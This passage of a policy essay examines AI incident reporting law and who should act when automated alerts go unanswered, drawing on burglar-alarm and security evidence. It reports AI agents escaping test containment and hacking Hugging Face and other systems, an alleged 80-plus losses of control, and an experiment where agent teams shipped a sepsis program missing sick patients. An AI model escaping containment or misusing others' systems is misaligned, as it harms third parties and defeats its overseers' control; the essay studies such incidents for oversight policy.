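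The argument for a duty seems stronger because a released model took part and the Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to act legal, the Code's reporting duties also apply throughout a model's life, including before customers use it. The argument is weakest on harm because, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, nobody stole customer data (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026).

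Küsters might well be right if the unreleased model had been the only one to escape. The law would then require less information about a company's most powerful model than about the weaker one it sells. He wants the Commission to explain how companies should report incidents that occur during testing, and notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

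### *People of California v. OpenAI Foundation*

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that in the weeks beforehand, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. If that is true, OpenAI had a chance to stop the attack before Hugging Face saw anything.

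The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also lists other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every case. Some of those cases may have been trivial, but 80 is far more than the one report Brussels is known to have received.

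Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A *public nuisance* is something that interferes with the whole community's rights, such as a factory that pollutes a river. Under this theory, the state can act without waiting for a particular victim to prove a loss. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### California, New York and the White House

California also has a reporting law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The two laws and one in Illinois define that term identically.

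Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face hack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the incident shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but they may not have hidden anything, and one break-in with limited damage may not show such an increase in risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably owed no report.

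They also object to the order of events these laws assume. A company has to decide whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk before it knows whether it must report it, but outsiders often need the report to make that judgment. Even when a company must report, the laws require little more than the date and a short description of the incident.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

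| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, signed in September |
| Who receives the information | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The companies' auditors |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Auditors in place by 31 December; standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

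An auditor could notice a near miss that no reporting law covers, such as a sandbox weakness that no model has yet used. But an auditor visits only occasionally and works for the company that pays it. None of the three would require a school or its monitoring vendor to report an alert that nobody read.

### Proposals for better reporting

The OECD has published a common framework for countries to record AI incidents. It defines an incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a *hazard* as an event that could have led to harm. These definitions suit unanswered alerts better than the AI Act's do, because the "use" of a system arguably includes ignoring it, and Emma's misdirected alert would count as a hazard. But the framework doesn't oblige anyone to report. A shared form would also show more about how responsibility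 was divided if it recorded when the software raised an alert, who received it and when someone acknowledged it.

Hennis points out that near misses appear nowhere in the AI Act but three times in the Code of Practice. A provider that has signed the Code must reconsider its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, but the AI Office may hear about the near misses only if a serious incident follows. Schools and hospitals have no equivalent rule for near misses.

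Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send NASA confidential reports of near misses, including ones they caused. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

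A similar system would let a carer report, without risking her job, that nobody reads the inbox at night. Excluding accidents would matter here too, so that Mrs Hale's family could still get the evidence about her case. But the system might work less well than in aviation. Pilots have a strong personal reason to report hazards because they are on the plane, and they know the reporting system exists. A deputy head who forgot to open an alert has less to gain from admitting it and may never have heard of the scheme.

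Outsiders also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. Researchers revealed the RubyGems incident, and a consumer group found the problems with the Kumma teddy bear. SB 53 requires California to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool that people in the EU can use. The tool is for alleged breaches of the AI Act, so it may not suit somebody who has found a dangerous flaw but doesn't know whether anyone broke a rule.

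In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared centre that would send each report to every affected company. Of these, the centre would be the most useful for products built on someone else's model. A researcher who finds that a model misses descriptions of strokes can't know which care agencies use it. The model's provider may not know either, so each integrator would still have to pass the warning on.

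### The case against wider reporting

More reports are useful only if someone can read them. The Commission unit that enforces the rules for the most capable models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. If five companies each reported 80 escaped agents a year, the unit would receive about 11 reports per employee, which seems manageable. But if 100,000 schools, hospitals and care agencies each reported two unanswered alerts a year, each of the EU's 27 national authorities would receive an average of about 30 reports every working day. In its draft, the Commission defends its narrow definition by saying that wider reporting would produce information that requires no action. Police who receive too many reports of child abuse material have the same problem.

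Like liability, a reporting duty can discourage organisations from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, accept that a duty triggered by a risk assessment could lead companies to skip the assessment or do it badly. They suggest setting minimum standards for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

Lawyers will worry that a report could be used as evidence. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. Even if the Commission respects it, a victim's lawyers may try to obtain the report. Reporting also carries security and privacy risks, because a description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and a report about a pupil may include her most private writing.

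Reporting may also take time away from the response. In a small agency, the manager who must fill in the form may be the person who should be visiting clients. For AI developers, Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice at first and a full account after the danger has passed. Where there is no immediate danger, they prefer periodic reports.

Periodic reporting seems the most practical option for monitoring tools. Each quarter, a vendor could tell the authority how many urgent alerts it had issued to each customer and how many nobody had acknowledged in time. The software could count these automatically, and the vendor wouldn't need to send any messages or pupils' names. The authority could telephone a school that hadn't opened its last 200 alerts. But it couldn't tell from the count why nobody had opened them, and once staff knew about the count, some would tap "received" just to reduce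 the number of unacknowledged alerts.

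## Default rules for alerts nobody answers

A quarterly count of unanswered alerts would reach a regulator too late to help the person in need. The immediate response depends on the default rules. A *technical default* is what the system does if nobody replies. It might do nothing, phone someone else, block an account or call the police. A *legal default* determines who is liable if the contract doesn't cover this.

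Every alert system has a technical default for unanswered alerts, even if nobody chose it. Mrs Hale's vendor sent one email and stopped, so its default was to do nothing more. The legal default influences the technical one. A vendor that owes nothing after the first email has little reason to make its software ring a second number, but it probably would if it had to pay when alerts went unanswered.

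### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law can do this by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If the agency could have protected Mrs Hale with a $5 phone call, while the vendor would have needed a $50 visit, the agency should bear the loss, because that gives it a financial reason to make the call.

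Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, restrict this idea to accidents that either party could prevent alone. Here a victim needs both detection and response, so it makes sense to look for the cheapest avoider at each stage. For detection, this is usually the vendor, which can improve one classifier for all its customers. For response, it is usually the deployer, because a school counsellor can speak in person to a pupil whom the vendor has never met. A legal default based on this division would make the vendor liable for careless misses and undelivered alerts, and the deployer liable for ignoring alerts it had received.

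An unanswered alert is a failure between detection and response. The school could have kept someone on call, or the vendor could have called another number, and either might have been enough. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when neither party knows which of them can take precautions at lower cost, both take too little care. Each pays for its own precautions, but those precautions also protect the other from liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other. One of their examples is two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning.

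They prefer fines for failing to take care, whether or not an accident follows. For example, a regulator could fine a school for every urgent alert that nobody answered within 15 minutes. But their argument assumes an ideal regulator, and a real one might struggle to check thousands of schools.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) suggest in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when nobody knows who can avoid a harm most cheaply, the law should place the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act. For unanswered alerts, that is probably the vendor. Its software can detect within minutes that nobody has replied, and the vendor can refuse to start monitoring until the school supplies two working phone numbers.

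Vendors would object to being held liable for failures by school staff they don't manage. A reasonable compromise would end the vendor's liability for the response once a named person at the school accepts the alert, so the school would still have a reason to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that escapes liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

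*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's new AI law, which keeps both developers and deployers exposed to liability in discrimination claims and divides it according to how much each was at fault. This seems fair, but the companies learn their shares only after somebody has sued, which is too late to settle who should have had staff on duty overnight to answer alerts.

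### What should happen after silence?

Suppose a school receives 100 alerts, of which 10 are real. Each of its two contacts has an 80% chance of answering an alert in time, independently of the other. The table compares four technical defaults.

| If the first contact doesn't answer | Real threats with no response | False alarms that bring police |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 2 | 0 |
| The alert moves to a second contact | 0.4 | 0 |
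| Police go at once | 0 | 18 |
| The alert moves to a second contact, and police go if that person doesn't answer either | 0 | 3.6 |

The first contact misses 20 alerts, 2 of them real and 18 false. The second contact misses a fifth of those, which leaves 0.4 real alerts and 3.6 false ones unanswered.

The last default looks best, because one extra phone call avoids most of the needless police visits. But it doesn't make any particular visit more likely to be justified. In both of the defaults that involve police, nine visits out of ten are for false alarms, because a contact's silence reveals nothing about whether the threat is real. If $p$ is the share of alerts that are real, $B$ the harm that a visit prevents when the threat is real, and $H$ the harm that a needless visit does, then sending someone after silence is worthwhile when

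$$pB > (1-p)H$$

If one alert in ten is real, $B$ must be more than nine times $H$. Sending an ambulance for a possible stroke easily meets that threshold. Sending armed officers to a teenager's door may not, especially if only one alert in a hundred is real, since $B$ must then be more than 99 times $H$.

The example leaves out several things, first that people tend to be unavailable at the same time. A head teacher and her deputy are both likely to be asleep at two in the morning, and both numbers may be wrong if the school's contact list is out of date. If the second contact answers only half of the alerts the first contact misses, one real threat gets no response under the second default, and police respond to nine false alarms under the fourth.

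The example also assumes that anyone who answers makes the right decision. If contacts wrongly dismissed one real threat in ten, the school would miss almost one of the 9.6 real threats that reached them, more than twice as many as it misses when both contacts are silent. The table leaves out the minutes spent waiting for each contact and any threats the software never flagged, and it counts every police visit as a successful response. Staff may also answer less often once they know the police will come anyway.

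### Evidence from burglar alarms

Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticizes Calabresi for condemning negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. The case for making vendors responsible when nobody answers an alert has a similar weakness, because it relies on guesses about what each party's precautions cost. Some measurements exist for burglar alarms, because American cities have tried several default rules for them.

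Under the traditional default, the alarm company rang the building and asked for the police if nobody answered. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94–99% of police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms. Some cities have therefore adopted *verified response*, under which police don't attend until a person or a camera has confirmed a break-in or an attempt.

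Since December 2000, private guards in Salt Lake City have checked buildings, usually for $35 a visit, before police respond to a burglar alarm. Police treat a confirmed break-in as a top priority. They went to 9,439 alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001. The average response time for the most urgent calls of all kinds fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002.

Blackstone and colleagues estimated the new rule's effect by comparing the city with a weighted mix of similar cities that had kept the old one. They associate verified response with 87% fewer police responses to alarms and 26% fewer burglaries. The drop in police responses is convincing because it was so large and sudden. The burglary result is much less certain because recorded burglaries rose until 2002 and the comparison used only nine other cities. The researchers do not claim that the rule caused the decline in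 burglaries.

In their figures, police counted 64 valid alarms in 2000 but only 5 in 2001. Police may have begun recording guard-confirmed burglaries as ordinary crime reports. If not, some real alarms may no longer have been reaching them.

Results elsewhere vary widely. Over two years, false alarms reported to police fell by 97% in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, where an official said the city rarely fined anyone. San Jose, California, dropped verified response after a spike in burglaries, according to SDM. The spike may have had other causes, so a city might abandon the rule even if it works.

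Milder defaults also help. According to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs (2012), part of the US Justice Department, Seattle and Montgomery County, Maryland, cut false alarms by about 60% through registration, fines and stricter checks by alarm companies. One such check is a second phone call before the company asks for police. SDM gives an industry estimate that this call prevents 30–50% of false dispatches, compared with 80% in the school example. Real second contacts are therefore probably harder to reach, or less able to say what has happened, than those in the example.

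Even two calls aren't enough to make alerts reliable when real incidents are very rare. Alarm companies in Sandy Springs, Georgia, already had to call the owner and, if necessary, a back-up contact before asking for police, much like the last default in the table, yet 99% of the city's 8,000 alarm calls in 2018 were false. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that false alarms fell by 77% in the first month after the city began requiring video, audio or in-person verification in June 2019.

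These cities also had to set a legal default for who bears the cost of false alarms. Sandy Springs began fining homeowners in 2012, and false alarms fell briefly before returning to their usual level. Los Angeles penalised addresses with repeated false alarms. Calls fell by 21%, but 96% of the alarms police attended were still false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*.

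Seattle bills the alarm company instead of the owner. City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* explains that higher fines on owners had made no significant difference, and that the companies, as the experts, should teach customers to use their systems. This is close to Calabresi and Melamed's advice to charge whoever can most easily get others to act. But it did not make the alarms reliable. Fewer than 4% of about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023 involved a confirmed crime, so in October 2024 the police stopped responding to alarms based on a sensor alone.

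Seattle's police still respond to panic alarms, which a person sets off deliberately, and the city's false-alarm law doesn't cover medical alarms. Monitoring software needs similar distinctions, because a default that suits a motion sensor in an empty shop would be dangerous for a woman who repeatedly struggles to find words.

### Automatic blocking in computer security

Computer security has moved towards acting before anyone replies. An intrusion *detection* system warns staff about suspicious traffic, while an intrusion *prevention* system can also block it. Blocking makes sense because an attack can spread within seconds, and a mistaken block is often easy to undo. Antivirus software, for example, can quarantine a suspicious file and restore it if it turns out to be harmless.

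Some automatic actions are harder to reverse. In April 2010, a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake an essential Windows file for malware, disabling computers around the world. Security teams have some reason to make the final decision themselves, as Target's did when it switched off automatic deletion. But this works only when somebody is there to decide, so a company could let staff decide during office hours and have the software quarantine files at night.

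A chatbot company could likewise pause a suspicious account until a reviewer checks it. But blocking can't treat a stroke or disarm a user, so the default in those cases has to bring in another person.

### One owner for each alert

A sequence of contacts works only if everyone knows whose turn it is. At any moment, one person should own the alert, with the responsibility to decide what to do and the power to do it. That person should remain the owner until someone else accepts the alert or the system formally reassigns it.

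Some evidence for this rule comes from an experiment on AI agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating just the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, which is over the $100,000 limit for the group. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, running each arrangement about 30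 times on each of five Claude models.

With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. Team members often didn't test the whole program, and when they noticed it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the average gap across models shrank by 84%.

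They then tried different ways of organising the team. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

Shared responsibility fails much as it did in Darley and Latané's bystander experiment, where responsibility was diffused. The safety lead had authority as well as a title, and could change any file in the project, including other agents' work. In a school's supply chain, by contrast, no single person can change both the vendor's threshold and the school's rota, so the contract needs to give the owner of an alert authority, such as permission to call an ambulance.

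The comparison is also limited because the agents worked towards a shared goal, never slept, didn't worry about being sued, and were writing software rather than answering alerts. The same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly in a second task, recommending news articles. Srinivasan and colleagues' results are a good reason for an organisation to try naming one owner with real authority, but they can't show how many more alerts its staff would answer.

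The owner should also be the person who cancels an alert. Kenwood's principal acted on an alert that others had already cancelled, so *a cancellation must reach everyone who received the alert*, including anyone they forwarded it to. This is possible only if people forward a link to the live alert instead of a screenshot. The cancellation must also stop any later step, such as an automatic call to the police. If officers are already on their way, someone has to tell the dispatcher. Seattle encourages alarm companies to do this by charging $30 if they cancel before officers arrive and $115 for a false burglar alarm if they don't.

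When contacts don't answer an alert, the system should record how long it waited for each one and what it did next, along with the names and times that any alert log should hold. Otherwise, an alert that nobody opened can later look the same as one that somebody read and sensibly dismissed. These records would also provide a measured response rate to replace the guess of 80%, and show whether both contacts tend to be unavailable on the same nights.

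### Objections

Sending police after every unanswered alert could make them respond worse to real emergencies. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) describes how officers grew complacent under the old default of sending police, and risked injury driving to alarms, while average response times reached 40 minutes. A police default can also make a school less careful, because somebody else will deal with the alerts it ignores. Billing the school for each needless visit would help with this, but it wouldn't compensate a pupil who found armed officers at the door.

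The alarm industry group SIAC objects to verified response. It says that about 85% of alarm users have no calls for service in a given year, and that the rule deprives responsible owners of police help. It prefers to suspend police response only for people who repeatedly cause false alarms. Similarly, a monitoring vendor could contact the police only for schools that normally answer their alerts. But pupils at the other schools would lose protection because their teachers didn't answer alerts, so those schools would need a different fallback, such as contacting a parent.

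Verification can also lead to more surveillance. Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* lists audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness as evidence that can justify sending officers, so an owner who wants police to come to an empty house has a reason to install cameras or microphones. A vendor that must verify a pupil's threat may want to read more of her messages or track her location. Often a phone call would be enough, as with Mrs Hale, who could have confirmed her symptoms herself. The vendor would have needed only her number and address, which its software could keep hidden until both contacts had failed to answer.

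These rules would be hardest for small deployers to afford. Making a larger company liable doesn't necessarily protect them, because a model provider might easily pass the cost on through higher fees, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out. Seattle warns alarm owners that alarm companies may pass on its charges and add administrative costs. Some customers may decide to go without an alarm. Blackstone and colleagues compared five-year averages before and after the change in Salt Lake City and found that new alarm permits fell by 62%.

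Paying a second contact $20 a night to be on call would cost a care agency $7,300 a year. That is about $7 per client for an agency with 1,000 clients, but $243 per client for an agency with 30. Ten agencies with 30 clients each could share one contact, which would bring the cost down to about $24 per client. The person on call would probably never have met Mrs Hale, but could still ring her and send an ambulance.
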